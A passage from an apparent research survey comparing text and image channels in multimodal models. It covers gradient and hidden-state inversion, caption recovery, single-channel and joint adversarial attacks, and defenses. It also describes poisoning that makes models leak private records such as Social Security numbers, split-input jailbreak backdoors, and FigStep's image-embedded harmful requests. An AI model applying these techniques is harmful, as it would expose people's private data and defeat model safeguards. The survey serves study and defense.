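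Text is harder to recover from models in which every token's vector depends on the whole passage, because the attacker can't work through it word by word. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a model of this type, TIGER's word overlap was 90.8 for one passage of 16 tokens and 60.3 for a batch of 16. For a single passage of 256 tokens, word overlap was 64.5 but a score that depends on word order was only 26.5, because many of the right words were in the wrong order. Even the weakest noise reported reduced the word overlap for the batch of 16 to 22.3, about the same as LAMP's 22.9.

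### Text and image gradients compared

These experiments can't be used to rank the channels of a multimodal model, because each attacked either text or images, and their batch sizes and measures of success differed. They do suggest when text or images are easier to recover. A server that receives clean gradients from a model that reads left to right can recover several short texts almost exactly without tampering with the model. The image attacks that Shan and colleagues tested needed a much smaller batch or a tampered model to produce recognizable pictures. Text's fixed vocabulary probably explains much of the difference, because an attacker can test words individually but has to get millions of pixel values right together.

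Text loses this advantage when noise obscures the gradient's structure, when the tokens outnumber the model's dimensions or when the attacker can't recover their order. Images can sometimes be recovered exactly too. Li and Li describe an earlier attack, SPEAR, that does this for large batches, but it relies on a kind of activation function that standard transformers lack.

### Searching for pictures with a written description

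An attacker may want only a few pictures from a batch. With Geminio, a dishonest server types a description, such as "Any weapon?", and reconstructs mainly the pictures that match. The attack has four steps:

1. The server collects unlabeled pictures and uses CLIP to measure how well each one fits the description.
2. It trains a tampered model whose loss is small for pictures that don't fit and large for those that do, then sends this model to the victim.
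3. The victim computes a gradient on its own batch. Pictures with a large loss tend to have large gradients, so the matching ones dominate the average.
4. The server reconstructs them by ordinary gradient matching.

Suppose one picture in a batch of 64 matches and has a gradient of size 100, while the others have gradients of size 0.1. The other 63 gradients add up to at most 6.3, so the average comes almost entirely from that one picture. Reconstructing it is then close to reconstructing a batch of one. Meanwhile, the server can train a normal model with the other participants.

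Shan and colleagues recovered recognizable versions of all three weapon pictures in one batch of 64 ImageNet pictures. In batches of 256 small pictures, their attack isolated 65.0% of the pictures that matched the description, and 65.7% of the pictures it isolated were matches. A picture counted as isolated if its gradient dominated the batch's gradient, so these figures don't measure image quality.

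In Geminio, the victim's model takes only images. The attacker uses text as a search tool, through a separate copy of CLIP, so Geminio doesn't show that a text input leaks images.

### Reconstructing both inputs of one model

The most direct comparison of the two channels comes from split inference. *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed both the picture and the text from a vision-language model's hidden states, the vectors passed from one layer to the next. It used Qwen3-VL-8B, split after layer 23 of the 36 in its language model, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, split after layer 20 of 32.

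The device runs the image encoder, the projector and the layers before the split. The attacker is the server, which receives the hidden states and processes them normally but also tries to recover the input. The attacker knows the parameters of the device's part of the model, which is realistic for models with public weights, and knows which hidden states belong to the image and which to the text.

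The attack makes a rough reconstruction and then refines it. For text, a small transformer predicts the token at each position. For images, a network uses the hidden states to reconstruct the projector's output, then the image encoder's features, and finally the pixels. Jin and colleagues trained both networks on public data, with up to 88,752 samples per dataset.

To refine the results, the attacker runs the reconstructed input through the device's part of the model and compares the hidden states with the real ones. The attacker then adjusts the pixels in 100 small steps. For each token predicted with less than 85% confidence, the attacker tries eight alternatives and keeps the one that fits best.

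The table shows results at the default splits. It gives image quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher values mean better reconstructions, and text results as percentages.

| Test data | Image quality: Qwen3-VL | Image quality: LLaVA-1.5 | Tokens correct: Qwen3-VL | Tokens correct: LLaVA-1.5 | Whole texts correct: Qwen3-VL | Whole texts correct: LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
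| VQAv2 (photos with questions) | 17.4 | 16.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 19.2 | 19.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 17.1 | 17.5 | – | – | – | – |
| FEVER (factual claims) | – | – | 97.9 | 99.6 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| MS MARCO (search text) | – | – | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |

On VQAv2, the attack recovered 119 of 120 questions exactly from either model. The recovered images kept their layout and general colors, but their color values were typically off by about 37 to 40 steps on the 255-step scale. For comparison, poisoning attacks such as Shadowcast limit their invisible changes to 8 steps.

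The model, the split and the attacker's knowledge were the same for both channels, and in VQAv2 the pictures and questions came from the same dataset. But each picture contained far more information than a question, with 338,688 color values compared to a handful of words. Jin and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures per dataset but only 120 texts. They also didn't test whether the attacker could read a name or number in a reconstructed picture, which would have made the comparison between the channels fairer.

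The depth of the split mattered less than one might expect. This table shows image quality for faces and the percentage of correct tokens for FEVER claims.

| Qwen3-VL layer | Image quality | Tokens correct | LLaVA-1.5 layer | Image quality | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 100.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 99.6 | 5 | 21.1 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 20.5 | 99.2 | 10 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
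| 17 | 19.3 | 97.6 | 15 | 19.7 | 99.9 |
| 23 | 19.2 | 97.9 | 20 | 19.2 | 99.6 |
| 29 | 18.4 | 96.1 | 25 | 19.0 | 98.7 |
| 35 | 17.7 | 91.4 | 31 | 18.6 | 96.8 |

Rough pictures can still reveal private facts. A classifier that looked for ten attributes, such as eyeglasses and hair color, was right 84% to 90% of the time on the reconstructed faces and 94% on the originals. These figures may overstate the leak, because some attributes are rare and a classifier can score well by always answering no. Simple classifiers applied directly to the hidden states scored 77% to 83% on a fairer measure, which gives equal weight to people with and without each attribute so that guessing scores 50%.

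Refinement helped text much more than images. It raised the share of texts recovered without error from 73.3% to 95.7%, averaged over all datasets and both models. For faces, it reduced the mismatch in hidden states by more than half but improved edge sharpness by less than 0.2 decibels. Jin and colleagues suggest that many slightly different pictures produce nearly the same hidden states. If so, attackers may be unable to recover the fine detail by any method. However, the refined pictures were also kept close to the rough ones, which may have limited the improvement.

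Recovery can also be poor because the attack is weak. Jin and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the VQAv2 tokens from Qwen3-VL hidden states, while an older method, PIA, recovered only 28% from the same states. Someone who had tried only PIA might have concluded that the text was fairly safe.

### Captions instead of pictures

An attacker can learn what a picture shows without reconstructing it. *CAPRECOVER* (Xiu and Zhang, 2025) describes a system trained to write captions from the features that an image encoder sends to a server. The system converts the features into a form that a ready-made language model can use to write the caption.

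For COCO photos processed by a CLIP encoder, 84% of the captions were close in meaning to the originals, by a similarity threshold Xiu and Zhang chose. (Another table in the paper gives 95% for apparently the same test.) For Flickr8K, which had only 6,000 training pictures, the share was 22%. Captions from MobileNet, a small encoder for phones, almost never passed the threshold.

Deeper features produced better captions. With ResNet50, another common encoder, a word-matching score rose from 0.24 after the first group of layers to 0.62 after the fourth and 0.70 at the final output. Jin and colleagues found that pixels became harder to recover with depth. A later split may therefore protect a picture's appearance while making its subject easier to describe, although the two experiments used different parts of different models.

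### Defenses on both channels

Researchers have tested adding noise to gradients as a defense for both text and images. Noise of 0.0001 hurt SOMP badly, reducing word overlap to 26.7 for single texts on GPT-2. For images, Shan and colleagues scaled the noise to the largest gradient in each layer. Noise at 10% of that gradient barely affected the images Geminio reconstructed, while noise at 50% severely damaged them. The two noise scales aren't comparable, and none of these tests used full differential privacy, which also caps each sample's gradient.

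Participants can also send only the largest gradients. The images Geminio reconstructed looked about as good when the victim set the smallest 95% of gradients to zero, and became hard to recognize only at 99%. Shan and colleagues argue that such heavy pruning or noise would also spoil the training. A participant could instead look for a few samples with suspiciously large losses, but an attacker who expects this check can train the tampered model to keep those losses low.

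For internal features, Xiu and Zhang propose that the device add random noise after one layer and remove it before the next. Accuracy stays the same, and caption scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.05 or less at three of the four depths they tested. At the shallowest depth, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.49, which they don't explain. In their equations, however, the device removes the noise before it computes the features it sends, so the server receives exactly what it would have received without the defense. The noise can therefore protect features that malware copies from the device's memory, but not features intercepted on their way to the server.

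*A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one defense for both the image and text channels. Many transformers add a position vector to each word or image patch, and the gradients of these vectors help an attacker put the pieces in order. The defense shuffles some of the pieces during training and gives the shuffled pieces the same "unknown" position vector. For text, it shuffles words only within windows of 32 tokens, which keeps the overall order intact.

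Ye and colleagues report that a defense that shuffles image patches or words makes models more resistant to gradient attacks without reducing accuracy. With 3% of patches shuffled, an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.5%. With half of the words shuffled, the text model BERT's accuracy at rating Yelp reviews rose from 70.1% to 70.7%.

The defense hides the order of the pieces more than their content, so an attack like SOMP, which starts by finding the words in a text, might still recover much of the text's vocabulary. Developers would also have to adapt the defense for the many newer models, including EmbeddingGemma-300M, that encode positions inside their attention layers instead of adding a position vector to the input.

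## Whether attacking the weaker channel exposes the stronger one

An attacker who controls one channel can often make a multimodal model fail, even when the others are clean. Attacking two channels together usually has about the same effect as the two separate attacks added together, or less. Poisoning can also make a model leak much more of its training data, but no published experiment appears to show that poisoning one channel exposes a secret stored in another.

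### Three kinds of weakness

A channel can be weaker than another in any of these ways:

- It carries less information about the answer, so a model retrained without it loses little accuracy.
- The model relies on it less, so scrambling it in a finished model changes few answers.
- It is easier to attack, so small changes to it cause many errors.

A model doesn't always make good use of its most informative channel. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, trained models to recognize styles of humor in videos of actors. Text was the most informative channel, with 74.9% accuracy on its own. In a model whose channels all adjusted their features to one another, the part that handled text was right only 56.4% of the time, even though the text held the same information.

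### One corrupted channel can override two clean ones

One might expect extra channels to protect a model, because two clean inputs should outvote a corrupted one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested this on models with three channels each. (This is a different team from the one that poisoned CLIP's encoders.) Their attack changes only channel i:

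$$\delta^{(i)}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\;x_{-i}),\,y\big)$$

Here f is the model, y the correct answer, $x_i$ the attacked input and $x_{-i}$ the untouched inputs. The attacker knows the model's parameters and looks for the change δ, within the limit ε, that increases the loss L most.

The models had to name actions in kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens), find objects in street scenes (KITTI) and judge whether movie reviewers were positive or negative (MOSI). The table gives average precision for finding cars in KITTI and accuracy in percent for the other two tasks. For the "channel removed" column, Yang and colleagues trained models on only the other two channels.

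| Task | Attacked channel | All clean | Channel removed | Channel attacked | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Picture | 30.2 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| | Motion | 30.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| | Sound | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Cars | Camera picture | 93.5 | 90.4 | 14.3 | 85.1 |
| | Laser depth map | 93.5 | 93.2 | 1.6 | 87.8 |
| | Stereo depth map | 93.5 | 92.8 | 3.6 | 89.8 |
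| Reviews | Sound | 79.8 | 78.6 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 73.4 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
| | Text | 79.8 | 69.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 |

Attacking a channel did far more damage than removing it. Removing the laser depth map lowered the car-detection score by 0.3 points, while attacking it lowered the score by 92. In the movie reviews, removing the sound lowered the score by about one point, while attacking it lowered the score by 23. A channel that adds almost nothing to a model's accuracy can still override channels that contribute more.

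Averaging the channels' scores didn't help either. Suppose two clean channels each score the right answer 4 points above a wrong one. If an attacker makes the third channel score that wrong answer 9 points above the right one, the wrong answer gets the higher average. An ordinary average doesn't limit how extreme one channel's score can be. Yang and colleagues also found that attacks built on single-channel models worked on the combined model, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its channels or what the other inputs contain.

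The table shows no simple rule for which channel is easiest to attack. In the reviews, text was the most informative channel, and corrupting it did the most damage, although the attacker could replace only one word per sentence. For cars, the camera picture was the most informative channel but the hardest to attack. The attack limits also had no common unit, even in the street scenes, where all three channels had the same numerical limit of 16 steps out of 256.

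### Looking for the channel that disagrees

Yang and colleagues' defense trains a small network to pick the odd one out. It receives the features of all k channels and outputs k + 1 probabilities, one for each channel being corrupted and one for all of them being clean. The model also has k + 1 ways to combine the features. Each of the first k leaves out one channel, and the last uses everything. The final features are a weighted sum:

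$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\,e_i$$

where $o_i$ is the detector's probability and $e_i$ the combination that leaves out channel i. If the detector is 90% sure that the sound is corrupt, 90% of the weight goes to the combination without sound.

The defense restored most of the lost accuracy, even against an attacker who had full knowledge of it, and barely affected accuracy on clean data. It left the original encoders unchanged. For the street scenes, Yang and colleagues trained 6.8 million parameters and kept 201 million fixed.

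The detector depends on the channels overlapping in content. It identified the corrupted channel at least 93% of the time on the street scenes. On the kitchen videos, where pictures, motion and sound carry different information, it recognized clean inputs as clean only 67% of the time. Among the review channels, corrupted text was the hardest to catch. It was detected 86% of the time, compared with 95% for sound, probably because sound and video contain too little of what the words express to reveal a clear mismatch. An attacker may therefore gain most from corrupting the most informative channel, because the others provide the weakest check on it. Yang and colleagues didn't test attacks on two channels at once, which could make the corrupted channels match each other and the clean one appear to be the outlier.

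*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models. Its detector, FlowGuard, compares the model's predictions from the text alone, the picture alone and both together. One attack it targets, FigStep, puts a harmful request inside a picture and adds a vague typed prompt. FlowGuard then measures little overlap between the text-only and picture-only predictions, and a large contribution from the picture that the text doesn't support. But many harmless requests also combine vague text with an informative picture. The paper gives the example of a photo of a cat with the question "What is this?" The detector has to separate such requests from attacks by degree, so a threshold that catches more attacks may also flag more ordinary questions.

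### Attacking a video model through its sound

Recent models that take video, sound and text can also fail when an attacker changes only the sound. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern and added it to every recording, leaving the video and the question unchanged. The most effective single goal for the noise was to push the audio encoder's output away from its normal value. This reduced the accuracy of VideoLLaMA2, an open model, from 95.6% to 11% on multiple-choice questions about videos. Combining this goal with five others reduced accuracy to 3.9%, and the model was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones before the attack (0.85 compared with 0.93).

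Attacks with two of the other goals tested whether corrupting the sound can change how the model uses the video. Jain and colleagues describe this type of attack, which draws a model's attention toward misleading features or away from useful ones. In this model, noise designed to draw attention to the corrupted sound changed 56% of the correct answers, while noise designed to turn attention away from the clean video changed only 19%.

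Hussain and colleagues' strongest attacks were loud, although they describe the distortion as low. By their own measure, the encoder attack added noise with about 1.5 times the power of the original recording, and the combined attack about four times. But loudness alone doesn't explain the failures, because another attack, aimed directly at the model's answer, added noise with 14 times the power of the recording and changed only 10% of correct answers.

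The attack's success also depended heavily on the model and the type of recording. Noise trained on everyday videos changed 96% of answers about them but only 14% of answers about musical performances. When Hussain and colleagues designed noise for the encoder of a newer model, Qwen 3 Omni, the encoder's output barely changed, with a cosine similarity to the normal output of 0.93, compared with 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2. The VideoLLaMA2 result shows that one channel can override the others in a modern model, but it may not be typical of current models.

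### The same budget in every channel

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, avoided the problem of comparing words with pixels by changing the encoded features instead of the raw inputs. They limited the change to each channel to the same fraction λ of that channel's feature size. If $x_m$ is the feature vector of channel m, the largest increase in loss is approximately

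$$\Delta L_m\approx\lambda\;\|x_m\|\;\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|$$

The last factor is the size of the gradient. For example, text features of size 10 with a gradient of 0.2 give a product of 2, while video features of size 4 with a gradient of 1 give a product of 4, so video is twice as vulnerable despite its smaller features.

With equal budgets, the channels differed clearly, and video was the most vulnerable on CMU-MOSEI, a larger collection of opinion videos. Yang and colleagues had found text the most vulnerable on MOSI. The two experiments used different models and measured different things. An attacker who replaces words or alters pixels has to work through an encoder, and may be unable to produce the most harmful feature change. An experiment that sets equal budgets inside the model therefore tests how the model combines its channels, not how easily an outsider can attack each one.

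### Attacking images and text together

Separate attacks on a model's image and text inputs can work against each other. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022) introduced Co-Attack, which coordinates them. In a model such as CLIP, the attacker wants to push the image and caption vectors apart. If both attacks shift their vectors one unit in the same direction, the distance between the vectors stays the same, but if each attack shifts its vector one unit directly away from the other, the distance grows by two units.

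In a model that combines image and text into a single vector, the shifts caused by changing the image and the text should point the same way. Co-Attack changes the text first and then chooses the image change to fit it.

Later papers report enough figures to calculate the interaction between the two attacks. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) split Co-Attack into its image and text parts. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) did the same for a newer attack, RAO. Both papers built their attacks on one model and tested them on another, TCL, which matches pictures with captions. *JECA^2* (2026) attacks models that judge whether a picture is fake and explain why.

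The table gives success rates in percent, with the rate without an attack taken as zero. The last column shows the success rate two attacks would reach together if they were independent.

| Attack | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Interaction | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack, finding captions | 4.6 | 9.4 | 15.2 | +1.2 | 13.6 |
| Co-Attack, finding pictures | 11.3 | 20.4 | 29.5 | −2.2 | 29.4 |
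| RAO, finding captions | 13.9 | 20.1 | 33.8 | −0.2 | 31.2 |
| RAO, finding pictures | 18.7 | 40.4 | 53.0 | −6.1 | 51.5 |
| JECA², judging fakes | 80.3 | 73.5 | 87.2 | −66.6 | 94.8 |

Only one of the five interactions is positive, at about one point. In the retrieval tests, the joint attacks did 0 to 3 points better than independent attacks would have, so coordination may have helped a little.

The large negative interaction for *JECA^2* is mostly due to the ceiling at 100%, since even a perfect joint attack would have had an interaction of −53.8. But the joint attack also succeeded less often than it would have if the two attacks succeeded independently, which suggests that pictures that resisted one attack tended to resist the other. An ordinary user couldn't run the text attack in *JECA^2*, because it requires permission to modify embeddings, the model's internal vectors.

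Other papers report only that both parts of a joint attack help, which is a lower standard than showing a positive interaction. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that removing either the image or the text attack weakened the result. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same, and also that optimizing the two attacks together worked better than running them separately. Removing either part of RAO would also weaken it, despite its negative interactions. Weissl and colleagues found a larger positive interaction, of six points, in search-based tests on Qwen3-VL.

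Large interactions are possible when an attacker splits one harmful input into two parts that each look harmless. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* treats these split attacks as a separate class. In one example, an attacker replaces the captions of certain clean pictures with prompts that break a model's safety training. The model then produces harmful content when it receives such a picture together with a harmful query. Two-trigger backdoors can work the same way if their training data make both triggers necessary. If neither part has any effect alone, the whole effect counts as interaction. Attackers have to design for this outcome, since just adding a second attack rarely produces it.

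### Poisoning that makes a model leak its training data

Attackers can also use one kind of attack to set up another. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model's training data so that the model would memorize private records the attackers had never seen. They then extracted the records with ordinary queries.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on medical forms, and an attacker wants one patient's Social Security number. The attacker knows what the form looks like but not the number. The attack has three steps:

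1. The attacker creates about 100 samples that contain the patient's form without the number, a question asking for it, and a random false number as the answer.
2. During training, the false numbers become less likely answers, while the hospital's real record makes the true number more likely.
3. The attacker gives the finished model the incomplete form and asks for the number.

An attacker who controls the training code can create the effect in step 2 by subtracting the loss on the false numbers:

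$$L=\sum_{\text{real}}\ell-\alpha\sum_{\text{false}}\ell$$

where ℓ is the usual loss for one sample and α sets the strength of the attack. Someone who only supplies data can't change the formula, and training on false answers would normally make them more likely. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore put a short string of tokens q before the prompt. They choose q to minimize

$$1-\cos\big(g(q,s'),\,-g(s')\big)$$

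Here g(s′) is the gradient for the false number s′ with the normal prompt, and g(q, s′) is the gradient with the extra tokens q. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, learning the poisoned sample makes the false number less likely under the normal prompt. To calculate q, the attacker needs a substitute model with the same design.

The experiment tried to extract secrets in 100 medical forms from three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and two versions of InstructBLIP. Without poisoning, the models revealed between 1% and 7% of the secrets at least 10% of the time. With poisoning, they revealed 91%, 96% and 98% of the secrets at least that often. An attacker who makes ten attempts has at least a 65% chance of getting a secret revealed at that rate. The poisoned models revealed 83%, 88% and 90% of the secrets more than half the time.

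The attack used 100 poisoned samples for each of the 100 secrets, or 10,000 in total. The training set had about 200,000 other samples, so the poisoning rate was about 5%. Targeting a single secret requires a rate of only about 0.05%. In a test on GPT-2 with one secret, the attack worked best with 100 poisoned samples and was weaker with 500 or 1,000. The models trained for 20 passes over the data, which gave them many chances to memorize a record.

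### Across attacks, but not yet across channels

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* shows that poisoning can make data extraction far more successful, but not that attacking a weak channel exposes a strong one. The false numbers, the extra tokens and the extracted secret are all text. In the real record, the number appears on the form, but it is apparently also the training answer, so the model can memorize it through text alone. The model uses the picture mainly to identify whose number to give.

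The results for text-only models support this reading. The data-only attack raised the share of secrets extracted from Llama 2 7B from 0% to 100%. If the leak depended on images, the attack should have failed on this model.

An experiment could separate the channels by putting half the secrets only in pictures the model has to read and the other half only in text answers. For each half, the researcher would compare picture-only poison with text-only poison, using the same number of samples. A rise in leakage when the poison and the secret are in different channels would be evidence that poisoning one channel increases leakage from the other.

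Some attacks have effects across channels, but they don't show that attacking the weaker channel exposes the stronger one. Training CLIP on mismatched captions can change how its image encoder handles pictures, but this doesn't reveal any pictures. Geminio lets an attacker use a written description to choose which pictures to reconstruct from a gradient, but the victim's model never receives the text.

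Al Mamun and colleagues also claim that their attack can get around differential privacy. Their test suggests that it may defeat weak noise, but doesn't show that it defeats meaningful differential privacy. With this protection, the GPT-2 model never wrote the secret when asked. They then ranked possible numbers by how much the loss rose when they changed a few digits. The true number came first only when the noise was so low that the privacy parameter ε was infinite, which means there was no formal guarantee. At ε = 10, it was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50, and the model itself performed poorly.

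In federated learning, one malicious participant out of ten was enough to extract at least 86% of the secrets from the three vision-language models. A defense called AlignIns stopped the attack in a test on GPT-2. It flags participants whose updates line up with the group's average to an unusual degree, and it identified the malicious one without rejecting any honest ones.

### Does balancing the channels make a model safer?

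Several recent methods train models to use all their channels more evenly, mostly to improve accuracy. If a model relies too much on one channel, this training might also seem to remove a weak point.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, measure reliance by swapping one channel's features between samples and recording how much the prediction changes. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the changes for two channels, the training penalty is

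$$L_{\text{dom}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(e^{\tau s_1}+e^{\tau s_2}\right)$$

The penalty falls mainly on the channel with the larger change. With τ = 10 and changes of 0.30 and 0.10, 88% of it falls on the first channel. A second term rewards the model for doing better than the average of its single-channel predictions. On one emotion-recognition test, the full method raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.7%. When both single-channel predictions were wrong, the combined model was right 18.4% of the time, up from 10.1%. Chen and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy and how much the channels interact, not resistance to noise or attacks.

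The two terms could have opposite effects on security. The penalty makes the prediction less sensitive to replacing one channel, which should help. But rewarding the model for combining clues can make it depend on every channel being correct. *The More, the Merrier* (Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that illustrates this, in which one bit records whether two others differ. A model needs both inputs to solve it, and flipping either one reverses the answer. If three channels each contained the full answer, a model could compare them and ignore a corrupted one. Redundant information and a way to notice disagreement are therefore more important for security than balanced use of the channels.

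Koutoupis and colleagues tested their method, ConFu, with distracting channels and noisy inputs, and it was more stable than earlier methods. But random noise is a much easier test than an attack. In *SoundBreak*, noise aimed at the audio encoder did far more damage than much louder noise designed for a different goal.

Kenneth and colleagues instead protected the dominant channel, text. Its features pass through the model unchanged, and the weaker channels use them as context. The weaker channels therefore can't degrade the text features, and the model kept the text accuracy that ordinary fusion had lost. Kenneth and colleagues didn't test attacks, but this design probably wouldn't stop an attacker. The model adds up the channels' scores using weights that depend on all the inputs, so a corrupted weak channel could still change the weights or produce an extreme score. A corrupted dominant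 channel would also affect the others, because they use its features as context.

Zhang and colleagues did test their method against attackers, but it balances vulnerability instead of reliance. They started with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, and added a penalty on the gradient in each channel:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|$$

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Channels with steeper gradients contribute more to the sum, so training penalizes them most. The table shows accuracy in percent on CMU-MOSEI for four versions of adversarial training under a strong ten-step attack on the features of all channels. With no defense, accuracy under this attack was zero.

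| Version | Standard training | Training attacks on weakest channel only | Penalty on weakest channel only | Penalty on all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 | 51.9 | 62.6 | 68.5 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8 | 60.0 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 | 65.0 | 63.5 | 65.6 |

Penalizing every channel worked best in all four versions. Training only against attacks on the weakest channel was worse than standard training in three, so a defender who strengthens only that channel may leave the others vulnerable.

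The protection was less reliable against attacks on the raw inputs. In a separate test with a smaller limit, the models with the full penalty were right between 9.6% and 53.7% of the time, depending on the version. The lowest figure came from FGSM-RS, which had done almost as well as any version against attacks on the features. On AVMNIST, a digit-recognition task with pictures and sound, the best version got only 11% right under the strong feature attack and lost nearly six points of accuracy on clean inputs.
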